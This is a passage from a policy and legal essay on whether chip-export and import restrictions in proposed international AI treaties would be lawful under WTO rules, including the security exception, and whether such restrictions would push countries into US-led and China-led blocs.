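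Letting companies apply for inspection without a request from their government would make the ban fairer and easier to defend, but it would reduce the pressure on governments. A company that could keep its foreign customers by accepting inspections would have less reason to lobby for a competent regulator at home.

Chip denial raises the same issue. MIRI's draft would refuse chips to a country that had not signed, even if it accepted the same limits and inspections as the members. It would be hard to argue that conditions in that country differed from those in member countries. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement fits the shrimp rulings much better because it treats countries according to whether they comply with the safeguards. An exemption like the Montreal Protocol's Article 4(8) would bring MIRI's draft closer to those rulings.

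No country has brought a WTO case against the trade bans in the Montreal Protocol itself. As more countries joined, fewer had reason to complain. An AI treaty with few founding members would probably face its greatest legal risk in its first years.

### Who can write an international standard?

Trager and colleagues' defence also relies on the International AI Organization's standards. Under the TBT Agreement, members must generally base their product rules on relevant international standards. If a rule serves an aim such as safety and follows those standards, a panel presumes that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily, though a complainant can try to prove otherwise.

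An organization can set international standards under WTO rules only if it is open to all WTO members. The WTO Appellate Body applied this test in a 2012 case about tuna. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its "dolphin-safe" labels on a standard from the International Dolphin Conservation Program, a regional agreement. The Appellate Body ruled that this was not an international standard because new countries could join the program only by invitation, which the existing parties had to approve by consensus. Invitations would have been acceptable only if any interested country received one automatically.

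An organization must also stay open "at every stage of standards development", so a small group of countries could not write the standards alone, admit others later and claim that the original standards were international. Trager and colleagues want both leading and less advanced AI states on the board, but they also suggest that a smaller group might start the regime. If that group excluded other countries while writing the first standards, it would lose the presumption. A body run like MIRI's two-member Executive Council would almost certainly fail the openness requirement.

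Secrecy could be a problem even with open membership. Trager and colleagues worry that information about advanced models could leak while standards are being written. To help protect dangerous knowledge, they suggest that a state might recommend a standard without the technical explanation, or that leading states might set some standards separately. But WTO members have agreed that international standards should come from a transparent process in which every country has a meaningful chance to contribute.

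The organization could reduce these difficulties by letting every WTO member help write the standards, including members without a certificate. It would not need a long record, since the tribunal ruled that a body can qualify after developing only one standard. *Tuna* (2012), a comment on the ruling, contrasts this leniency with the tribunal's closer scrutiny of how a body works.

Even a fully open organization would gain less from the presumption than Trager and colleagues suggest. The TBT Agreement covers standards for products and the processes used to make them. Rules for training a model might be covered, but rules about the powers and competence of a national regulator probably would not. The agreement does not cover services, so the presumption would not protect a ban on online chatbots. It also would not protect limits on chip exports.

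The presumption also does not excuse discrimination. The American dolphin-safe labels broke the TBT Agreement's separate rule against treating some countries' products less favourably, even though Mexico failed to show that they restricted trade more than necessary. A ban could follow an international standard and still break that rule if officials applied it more strictly to a rival than to an ally.

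### Asking for a waiver

Members could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking the WTO for a waiver, which temporarily releases countries from particular obligations. Participants in the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep rebel groups from funding wars with diamonds, trade rough diamonds only with each other. The WTO granted a waiver for this restriction in 2003 and has renewed it several times. The European Union still cited the waiver as the legal justification for its restrictions in *European Union #229 (v.4)* (2024), a notification to the WTO that it revised in February 2025.

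The diamond waiver was unusually easy to accept. According to the United Nations, almost all countries that produce, process or trade diamonds take part in the scheme, so the restrictions shut out few traders. The European Commission (2011) expected an extension of the waiver to have minimal economic importance for the EU. AI chips are worth far more, and countries without them would have much stronger reasons to object.

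A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of WTO members, or more than 120 votes, but members normally decide by consensus. One excluded country could therefore cause long delays unless the others were willing to force a vote. China would almost certainly oppose a waiver that let treaty members deny it chips, so a waiver would be more realistic if China joined the treaty, particularly if the treaty also offered smaller countries supervised access to chips.

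Members may also change the most-favoured-nation rule. Zhou notes that recent proposals for WTO reform have called it into question. A looser rule would make it easier to give treaty parties better terms than outsiders, but members would still need an exception to Article XI to refuse to export chips.

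## Could governments rely on the WTO's security exception?

A government that could not defend its AI trade restrictions as safety measures might claim that they protect national security. WTO panels demand less justification for a security measure than for a safety measure, but the security exception applies only in a few listed situations. It would probably cover refusing chips to a country whose army would use them. Judging by rulings so far, it would probably not cover refusing chips to a friendly country in peacetime or banning that country's chatbots.

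### What the exception covers

Under GATT Article XXI(b), a WTO member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials or military supplies, or take place "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Article XXI(c) also permits actions that fulfill a member's UN Charter duties to maintain peace and security. Article XXI(a) lets a government withhold sensitive information, which could matter if its evidence about a secret AI project came from spies.

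The nuclear clause would rarely help. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel read "relating to" as requiring a "close and genuine relationship of ends and means". An exporting country might meet that standard by refusing chips to a laboratory that would use them to simulate nuclear explosions, but not by refusing them to every buyer in every non-party.

The military clause is more promising. It covers the arms trade and trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly" to supply a military establishment. The clause depends on the purpose of the trade, not on all the chips' possible uses. The exporter would therefore have a good case if the order for 20,000 chips came from a cloud company that mainly served its country's army, but a poor one if the company sold translation software.

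For sensitive exports, Ikeda (2023) considers factors including an item's military sensitivity, military tension, and support from an international arrangement such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate export controls. AI chips are militarily sensitive, but they also have many civilian uses. Licensing based on who would use the chips would fit the military clause better than MIRI's blanket presumption of denial. Governments would find it particularly hard to use this clause to defend the scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues, because that scheme covers only civilian AI.

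GATS, the services agreement, has a similar exception for services that provision a military establishment. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) sets the two texts side by side. The GATS version also requires members to inform the WTO's services council of such measures. The exception could justify refusing to rent chips to a foreign army, but not banning a chatbot for schoolchildren.

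| Clause | Could it cover refusing AI chips? | Could it cover banning AI consumer products? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials | Only if the chips had a close link to nuclear materials | No |
| Military supply | Yes, if the chips would supply a military | No |
| War or other emergency | Yes, in a grave international crisis | Only in such a crisis, and only for products with a plausible link to it |
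| UN Charter duties | Yes, if the Security Council required it | Yes, if the Security Council required it |

### What counts as an emergency

No panel interpreted Article XXI until 2019. In 2016 Russia had stopped Ukrainian road and rail cargo bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing directly into Russia. The cargo had to go through Belarus, and some goods could not cross Russia at all without special permission. When Ukraine complained to the WTO, Russia argued that a panel could not review a measure once a government had invoked national security. The United States, a third party in the case, also considered the matter unsuitable for a panel to decide.

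The panel disagreed. It reasoned that the listed situations are there to limit a government's discretion, which they could not do if the government alone decided whether they existed. The panel also examined the 1947 negotiations, in which the American delegate had wanted an exception wide enough for genuine security measures, but not so broad that countries could use it for measures with "a commercial purpose".

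In the panel's view, an emergency in international relations generally means armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a country. Political and economic disputes are not enough unless they also give rise to defence, military or public-order interests. The panel found that the situation between Russia and Ukraine qualified, noting that the UN General Assembly had recognised it as involving armed conflict and that several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia.

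Once the panel had found an emergency, it required very little else. A government may generally define its own essential security interests, as long as it does so in good faith. It must explain them more precisely when the emergency is further removed from war. The measure must also be a plausible way of protecting those interests. Russia had described its interests only vaguely, but the panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was so serious, and Russia won.

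A 2020 WTO panel ruling on Saudi Arabia showed that a measure can still fail the plausibility requirement. Saudi Arabia cut diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar in 2017. The Qatari broadcaster beIN could not get Saudi lawyers to act against beoutQ, a pirate service that copied its sports channels, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute the pirates. The panel accepted that the break in relations was an emergency, and that keeping Saudi lawyers away from Qatari clients could plausibly protect the country's security. But it saw no connection between protecting security and not prosecuting the pirates, which also hurt rights holders from other countries.

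In December 2022, WTO panels in four parallel cases rejected an American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium protected national security. The United States had argued that worldwide overcapacity was driving up imports and weakening industries its defence depended on. Third World Network reported that the panels did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or other emergency. They held that an emergency had to be at least comparable to war in its effect on international relations.

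Another panel ruled the same month on a US requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". The United States had introduced the requirement after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory in 2020. The panel accepted that the United States and others were seriously concerned about human rights there. But it held that an emergency meant a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, and found that the situation fell short of this because the United States was still trading and cooperating with Hong Kong in most areas.

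A government that wants to use Article XXI's emergency clause has to prove that the emergency exists, which is the main difficulty. It also has to explain in good faith what it is protecting and show a plausible connection between that interest and the trade measure. It does not have to show that a milder measure would have failed, as it would under the general exceptions. Article XXI also lacks the rule against unjustifiable discrimination that defeated the first US shrimp ban.

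### Would the danger from AI be an emergency?

Suppose the country that ordered the 20,000 chips is a stable democracy on good terms with the exporter. It declined to join the treaty because its parliament objected to foreign inspectors, and nobody thinks it is planning a war. The exporter refuses the order and claims that dangerous AI has created an emergency in international relations.

The exporter could argue that the buyer need not have caused the emergency. Article XXI(b)(iii) requires only that the exporter act while an emergency exists. The American delegate said in 1947 that the negotiators particularly had in mind the period before the United States entered the Second World War, when it kept its imports and exports "under rigid control". If the United States and China were close to conflict over superintelligence, an exporter could plausibly worry that one of them would obtain the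 chips through a neutral country.

Some of the panel's wording in the Russian case would also help the exporter. The panel's definitions of an emergency included a danger that requires urgent action, and its examples of essential security interests included protecting the population from external threats. A government that sincerely expected uncontrolled AI to kill its citizens would have an interest of that kind. It could cite the treaty as evidence that many countries shared its fear, especially if the treaty allowed military force against a superintelligence project, as MIRI's draft does.

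The buyer would reply that the clause concerns a crisis in relations between countries, whereas this danger comes from a technology. The panels did not treat steel overcapacity as an emergency, even though it was also an international problem and governments had discussed it for years. The buyer and exporter still have embassies in each other's capitals and trade normally in everything else. The treaty would also restrict chip sales indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with a need for urgent action. If a long-term risk were enough, governments could declare an emergency over climate change or future pandemics and avoid the stricter tests of the general exceptions.

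The buyer has the better case under the existing rulings. The exporter's case would be stronger if an AI-enabled attack had already damaged several countries, or if governments were threatening force over a hidden superintelligence project. But under MIRI's plan, chip denial has to begin before such a crisis, when the exporter's case is weakest.

Even during an emergency, the exception might not cover every import ban. A member could plausibly ban a chatbot that might collect information about its officials for a hostile government. But a ban on a water pump designed with an uncertified model would have little to do with the emergency, much like Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates. The TBT Agreement accepts national security as a legitimate aim for product rules even without an emergency, but its other limits would still apply.

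### The US view that each country decides

The United States rejects these rulings. In March 2026 it submitted *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, which asks WTO members to adopt a binding interpretation of the security exceptions. Each member would decide for itself whether a measure was necessary and whether one of the listed situations existed, and a panel could only note that the member had invoked the exception. The paper argues that litigation is futile because no government would withdraw a measure it considered essential to its security.

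*The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article, concludes that neither government practice nor earlier cases support the view that Article XXI is entirely for each country to judge. The record from 1947 partly supports both sides. The American delegate said then that nobody could claim a valid security measure violated the rules, but that a country harmed by one could still seek redress. The panel in the Russian case took the whole record as evidence that the exception was subject to dispute settlement.

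In December 2024, the Biden administration proposed that affected countries should seek redress through "non-violation" complaints, according to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). A country that wins such a complaint can receive compensation for lost trade benefits, but the other country can keep its measure. It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports this proposal. A country refused chips might find the remedy hard to use, because non-violation cases have usually concerned lost sales rather than lost supplies.

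The American interpretation would remove most of the legal risk from an AI treaty's trade clauses, including a ban on water pumps. But it would also let countries outside the treaty cite security whenever they cut off minerals or machinery that treaty members needed. WTO members can adopt such an interpretation by a three-quarters majority, the same share a waiver requires, but they have not done so.

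### A resolution from the Security Council

A binding UN Security Council resolution would avoid the argument about whether an emergency exists. The Council can declare a threat to international peace and then require every UN member to stop certain trade. It has used this power to ban sales of weapons and nuclear technology to North Korea. If it ordered countries not to supply AI chips to a particular state, Article XXI(c) would protect those that obeyed. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties.

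Such an order would require even countries that had never signed the AI treaty to stop selling the chips, because every UN member has agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. A resolution that only encouraged countries to restrict chip sales might not create the obligation that Article XXI(c) requires. The AI treaty could not create that obligation by itself, even if it mentioned international peace and security.

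The Council needs nine votes out of 15 to adopt such a resolution, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it. If the United States and China led the treaty, they would presumably support a resolution, but Russia could still veto it to protect itself or an ally. If China stayed out, it would veto an order to deny it chips. A resolution is most realistic against a small country with no powerful ally.

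A veto can also weaken sanctions that the Council has already adopted. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. The sanctions remained in force, but the UN lost its main group for investigating violations. A chip embargo would need similar monitoring for years.

### China's complaint about US chip controls

China has already challenged the denial of AI chip exports at the WTO. On 12 December 2022, two months after the first broad US controls, it requested formal consultations (case DS615). According to *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, a page from the Office of the US Trade Representative, China claimed that the controls broke the most-favoured-nation rule and the GATT ban on export restrictions. It also made claims under the WTO's agreements on investment, intellectual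 property and services.

A USTR spokesman replied that the WTO was "not the appropriate forum" for national security issues, according to TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022). Russia and Taiwan asked to join the talks, with Taiwan citing its companies' 26% share of global semiconductor revenue in 2021. USTR repeated in its answer to Taiwan that the WTO could not review national security questions.

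China could have requested a panel after 60 days of unsuccessful consultations. In January 2026, more than three years after China requested consultations, USTR still listed the case as pending, with no panel.

China may have decided that a ruling was not worth seeking, since the United States could block it by appealing. China might also lose, because the United States has justified its controls by citing China's military use of advanced computing, and the military clause fits this dispute much better than it fits a friendly country's order. A narrow reading of the exception could also harm China, which has cited national security for its own export controls on minerals such as gallium and rare earths. In the Russian case, as Weiler and colleagues show, China urged the panel to use "extreme caution" and respect each country's discretion over its own security interests.

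### What a WTO ruling is worth now

WTO members adopt a panel's report automatically unless they all agree to reject it or one side appeals. An appeal suspends adoption until the Appellate Body rules, but the Appellate Body has no members. The losing side can therefore leave a case unresolved indefinitely by appealing, which lawyers call appealing "into the void". The United States did this in January 2023 with the steel, aluminium and Hong Kong rulings. Saudi Arabia also appealed, and Qatar dropped its case after the two countries restored relations. Of the security rulings described above, only the one on Russia became binding.

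The United States continues to block new appointments to the Appellate Body. On 24 November, Colombia proposed for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the vacancies, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused, arguing that the Appellate Body had repeatedly created rights and obligations that members never agreed to.

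Some WTO members have set up a substitute appeals process called the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They agree in advance that arbitrators will hear any appeal between them, so the losing side cannot leave the case unfinished. China, the European Union and Japan take part. If the Netherlands or Japan refused to sell China chipmaking equipment, China could pursue a case to a final ruling and eventually obtain permission to retaliate. It could not do this against the United States, which has not joined the arrangement.

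Countries sometimes retaliate without WTO permission. In 2018 China responded to American steel and aluminium tariffs with tariffs of its own, more than four years before it won its case against them. Another panel later ruled that China's retaliation also broke WTO rules, and China blocked that ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. In 2021 the European Union gave itself the power to retaliate when an opponent blocks a case in this way. A small country that lost a chip order could do much less, since its tariffs would barely affect a large exporter.

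Countries still find rulings useful. Brazil asked for its panel in November even though the United States could appeal an unfavourable report. At the same meeting, China and Türkiye again asked members to delay considering a panel report on Turkish restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles, because the two were still negotiating a settlement. A ruling can strengthen one side in such talks even if it never becomes binding.

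Reform efforts in 2026 have not changed this. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that the March ministerial conference in Yaoundé produced no meaningful outcome on reform. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the council met for two days in October without deciding on any reform proposals. On 27 October, members held an information session that covered making panel reports final, which would stop countries from appealing into the void. The WTO (2026) expected to hold the next open session on broader reform on 9 December.

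In its March paper, the United States also supports "closed" agreements, whose benefits go only to the countries that join. It argues that withholding benefits gives outsiders a reason to accept the same obligations, which is the reasoning behind many AI trade clauses. But adding a closed agreement to the WTO's rules requires consensus, so a country that expected to be left out could block it. Outsiders also keep their ordinary WTO rights under existing closed agreements, such as the one on government procurement, so a country refused chips under a similar agreement could still complain.

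### Lawful or merely unchallenged

The American chip controls have operated since 2022 without a WTO ruling. An AI treaty's export clause could go just as long without one if countries outside the treaty preferred to bargain for access to chips or expected an appeal to block their case. The lack of a ruling might be enough for the United States, which does not accept that a WTO panel can judge its security measures.

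The security exception would be a weaker basis for a treaty that needs many exporters to act together. A Dutch or Japanese government would have to consider that a challenge could end in a binding ruling, and companies that wanted to keep selling could use that risk to argue for weaker controls. If the Netherlands lost such a case and let ASML resume sales to a non-party, the United States could not make up for those sales by continuing to refuse its own exports.

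## Would the clauses push countries into rival blocs?

Trade clauses in an AI treaty would probably divide the world much less if the United States and China founded the treaty together, because countries that stayed out would have almost nobody left to buy advanced chips from. If China stayed out, members would be refusing trade to the one country that could build a rival bloc around its own technology.

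### Who founds the treaty

MIRI's draft puts the United States and China in charge of the Executive Council from the start. Scher and colleagues would let other influential states join the council later, but want rule changes to need the agreement of only a few governments. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that if the two countries and their close allies were all members, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Most countries that already own many chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. Russia could still lead a group of countries that stayed out, but it would have no good chips to offer them.

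Belfield thinks an agency of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* lists three obstacles to including China: general hostility between the US and China, China's objections to US chip controls, and Western fears of spying.

A club without China could lead to a second club around China, with each refusing to trade with the other. Nobody proposes this outcome, but critics of the trade clauses fear it.

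| Founders | Main outsiders | Where outsiders could get AI technology | Who could retaliate effectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Countries with few chips | Smugglers, old chips and open-weight models | Hardly anyone |
| United States and allies | China and its partners | Chinese chips and models | China |
| Two opposed clubs | Each other's members | Their own club | Both clubs |

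The joint coalition could also split into two blocs. Each founder would have a veto and its own chips, companies and friendly governments. MIRI's draft would require a country that leaves to give up its large chip clusters, but the other members would struggle to enforce that against a nuclear power. If the founders fell out, smaller members might have to choose between them within months.

### How exclusion could harden a division

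Suppose the members of a treaty refuse to sell chips to a large country. That country's government pays local companies to make substitutes and looks for friendly countries to buy them. It also withholds something the members need. Each side then presses undecided countries to stop trading with the other. As distrust grows, officials and scientists on the two sides stop discussing accidents and safety tests, so each side knows less about the danger from the other's AI.

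The steps are plausible, but the evidence for them varies a good deal.

### Substitutes: the Cold War embargo

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep weapons and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. It had no founding treaty, and each member could veto another's request for an exception. It grew to 17 members and closed in 1994.

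The Soviet Union developed substitutes for Western computers. In the late 1960s its government decided to build copies of IBM's System/360 computers, and Soviet agents collected Western designs for decades. The copies worked, but by the 1980s Soviet computing was roughly ten years behind the West. Soviet computers never became attractive enough to draw many countries away from Western suppliers.

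CoCom did not create the blocs, because the Soviet Union already controlled most of Eastern Europe when CoCom began. China is a better test of whether exclusion pushes countries together. From 1952 to 1957, CoCom's members banned the export of more goods to China than to the Soviet Union, and China did most of its trade with the Soviet bloc, which fits the argument. But a political quarrel split China and the Soviet Union around 1960, even though both were still under embargo and the United States was still refusing all trade with China.

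China's present chip industry also has causes besides US export controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad US controls. A third round in 2024 raised 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. The controls probably increased this spending, but Chinese chip output still falls well short of demand. A treaty that kept the same controls would add little to China's existing incentive to make its own chips.

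### Retaliation: rare earths

The evidence for retaliation is stronger. On 2 December 2024, the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optics and ammunition.

China has an even stronger position in rare earths, a group of metals needed for powerful magnets and for parts of chipmaking machines. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks, shortages stopped some car production in the United States, Europe and Japan.

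On 9 October China announced much wider controls, just after the United States had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it. Under China's new rules, goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% of their value. The United States had used the same approach to control foreign chips made with American technology. Chinese officials would also review, case by case, exports for making chips at 14 nanometres or finer.

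The two presidents agreed a truce three weeks later. China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026, and the United States put its extension of the blacklist on hold for a year. The licensing rules from April stayed in place.

Smaller countries are also exposed to retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which left carmakers short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. The Netherlands would be essential to any chip embargo because it is home to ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips.

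So a US-led club should expect China to retaliate against whichever member is most likely to give way. Members could develop other sources of rare earths, but slowly. After China interrupted shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60%.

But the 2025 dispute did not lead to two closed blocs. Each side had something the other badly needed, and both backed down. Retaliation may lead members to weaken an embargo before it divides the world into blocs. If China joined the treaty, its minerals would strengthen the coalition, since the MIRI team expects members to restrict outsiders' access to raw materials for AI hardware.

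### Countries in the middle: the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted nearly every country into tiers by its access to AI chips. Eighteen allies could have bought chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could have bought almost none. Most countries would have been in a middle tier, with an allowance of about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027. Small orders and chips for specially approved companies would not have counted towards that allowance.

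The 20,000-chip order in the earlier example would have used 40% of a middle-tier country's allowance of 50,000 chips. The full allowance could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 23 days, so it would have limited a country's commercial ambitions more than it limited dangerous training.

The tiers divided US partners, with ten EU countries in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. A middle-tier government could double its chip allowance by making an agreement with Washington, but the rule set no criteria for reaching the top tier.

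In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying that second-tier status would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. Because companies never had to comply, nobody knows whether those countries would have turned to Chinese suppliers. But the episode shows how hard it is to maintain a ranking that offends allies, even for the country with the most chips to withhold.

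### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Since then, each power has built its own grouping. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. The EU joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

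China's answer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Any state may join. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists its priorities as training and technology for developing countries, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to approve it and that the organization was still preparing to become fully operational.

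Many governments would rather not choose between the US and China. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) counted 25 signatories to the Pax Silica declaration and 38 WAICO members about a month after WAICO's founding, with some countries in both. The US State Department had drafted a letter warning 35 partner governments against "duplicative initiatives", but had not sent it. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) said the warning had reportedly reached them by September, and concluded that neither grouping was yet a settled bloc. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) argued the same month that South-East Asian countries could still work with both.

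Countries may be losing room to work with both sides. In November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). None of the nine is among the 37 WAICO members that SESEC lists. Countries seem willing to sign general statements with both sides, but those that promise to protect technology with one side have so far not joined the other's organization.

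The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). Yet the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

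Joining Pax Silica doesn't guarantee chips either. Singapore helped found it, but the US rule of November 2026 requires licences for Singapore and four other countries because of smuggling. Three of those four (Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil) belong to WAICO. A country comparing the two groups could reasonably conclude that joining the American one would bring some goodwill but no firm right to buy chips.

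China can offer technology to countries in the middle without exporting many chips. The Next Web reports that people downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models three billion times in six months. An export embargo on China would not stop other countries from using these models, but an import ban on them would force treaty members' trading partners to decide whose AI to build on. The import ban would therefore probably put more pressure on countries in the middle than the embargo would.

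### Contact on safety

Export controls have not usually ended talks between rivals. While CoCom restricted Western exports to the Soviet bloc, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences and set rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in May 2024, 19 months after the broad chip controls began. That November their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

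Such contact is fragile, though. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. A government could suspend AI talks just as easily to protest against a treaty's trade clauses.

Some of MIRI's other clauses might reduce contact between members and non-members more than the trade clauses would. Under MIRI's proposal, members and their citizens could not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned AI research anywhere, and governments would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states. A safety researcher might avoid a conference in a country outside the treaty for fear of discussing a banned method by accident.

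### Would the blocs form anyway?

Belfield's main reply to the charge that the Secure Chips Agreement would antagonise China is that US chip controls already exist, have bipartisan support and will probably continue. The agreement would at least let China buy chips again if China met the agreed safeguards.

Belfield's 2024 reply is now weaker in one respect. The US has allowed some chip sales to China again, so China can regain some access under the existing controls through trade bargaining. But a concession won that way can be withdrawn in the next dispute, and it gives China no reason to supervise its AI developers more closely. Access tied to safeguards would be more useful, provided that China believed it could meet them. If US allies alone wrote the safeguards and employed the inspectors, China would have good reason to doubt that it could ever pass.

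Pax Silica would be a poor foundation for such an agreement as it stands. Its members have promised one another secure supplies, but the group has set no AI safety standards that China could meet to regain access. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a related declaration in June that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation.

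Blocs may also have causes that no treaty would remove. *Digital Disintegration*, an academic article, describes the growth of "techno-blocs", coalitions that control key inputs for AI and exclude others. The article attributes these blocs largely to governments' alarm at the power of a few private companies over those inputs. If that is right, governments would keep looking for trusted suppliers even if every AI treaty proposal failed.

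These replies show that a treaty would not create the division, but it could still deepen it. The present controls are mostly American, so other governments can interpret them loosely or trade with both sides. A treaty would make the controls a shared duty, and members could no longer stay on good terms with China by blaming Washington for them. That could be a much larger change for the Netherlands or South Korea than for the United States.

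### The complaint of hierarchy

Most countries will never make advanced chips or train frontier models. Their most likely objection to these treaties is that a few powerful states would decide what everyone else may have.

Belfield expects critics to make the same complaint about the Secure Chips Agreement as about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty promised members without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology, and committed all members to pursue disarmament. Decades later, the five nuclear-armed members still had their weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear powers has joined. But only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The hierarchy between members with and without nuclear weapons caused lasting resentment but did not split the membership into blocs.

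The AI proposals differ in how unequal they are. MIRI's draft would apply the same ceiling on training to a poor country and to the United States, but only the United States and China would start with a veto. The Secure Chips Agreement would let any compliant country buy chips, but Belfield also explores a joint frontier project led by the United States and its allies, which would leave other countries depending on a project they did not control. Trager and colleagues come closest to meeting the complaint by proposing a governing board that would include independent experts and states without frontier AI.

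Developing countries already feel overlooked. *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), published by the South Centre, an organization of developing countries, argues that the many recent AI summits have produced a framework that neglects these countries' priorities. China has used this complaint effectively. When WAICO launched, President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

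### The cost of certification

A small country might also fail a certification scheme because a regulator is expensive. Suppose its companies make $1 million a year in profit from selling AI software abroad. A regulator that costs $3 million a year would not be worth setting up for those sales alone, so the country would lose them without having done anything dangerous.

The loss would stay small if the country's other exporters used only models trained in certified states, since their goods could still enter members' markets. It would be much larger if members also refused to sell the country chips or model access, because that would affect hospitals, banks and universities too. A light form of certification would be enough for a country with no frontier developers. Its government could show that it tracks large chip shipments and bans large training runs, without employing experts to supervise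 model development.

### Gulf chip buyers

The Gulf states have little chip industry but plenty of money and energy, so they can become large owners of AI chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Belfield thought might resent a treaty's limits, have since obtained chips through direct deals with the US government. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each country's leading AI company.

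These deals reward political loyalty at least as much as careful supervision. G42, the Emirati company, had begun removing Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) linked a further relaxation of US chip curbs on the Emirates to the country's support in a conflict with Iran. The Emirates and Qatar then signed the San Francisco Declaration, while neighbouring Oman joined WAICO.

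A Gulf government could easily afford a regulator, but it might not want a treaty that replaced its special terms with rules open to everyone. Its chips would also give it bargaining power. The MIRI team considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join the coalition, since refusing to sell them more would do little about the chips they already have. Each large sale before a treaty therefore makes it more important to recruit the buyer and harder to threaten it.

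### Taiwan

Taiwan is in nearly the opposite position, since other countries depend on its factories but its disputed status may keep it from signing.

Negotiators have found ways to include Taiwan in agreements before. It joined the WTO in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and some fisheries agreements let it accept their rules as a "fishing entity". An AI treaty could use a similar phrase for any territory that controls its own chip exports. Taiwan can also act without a treaty, as it did in June 2025 when it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers.

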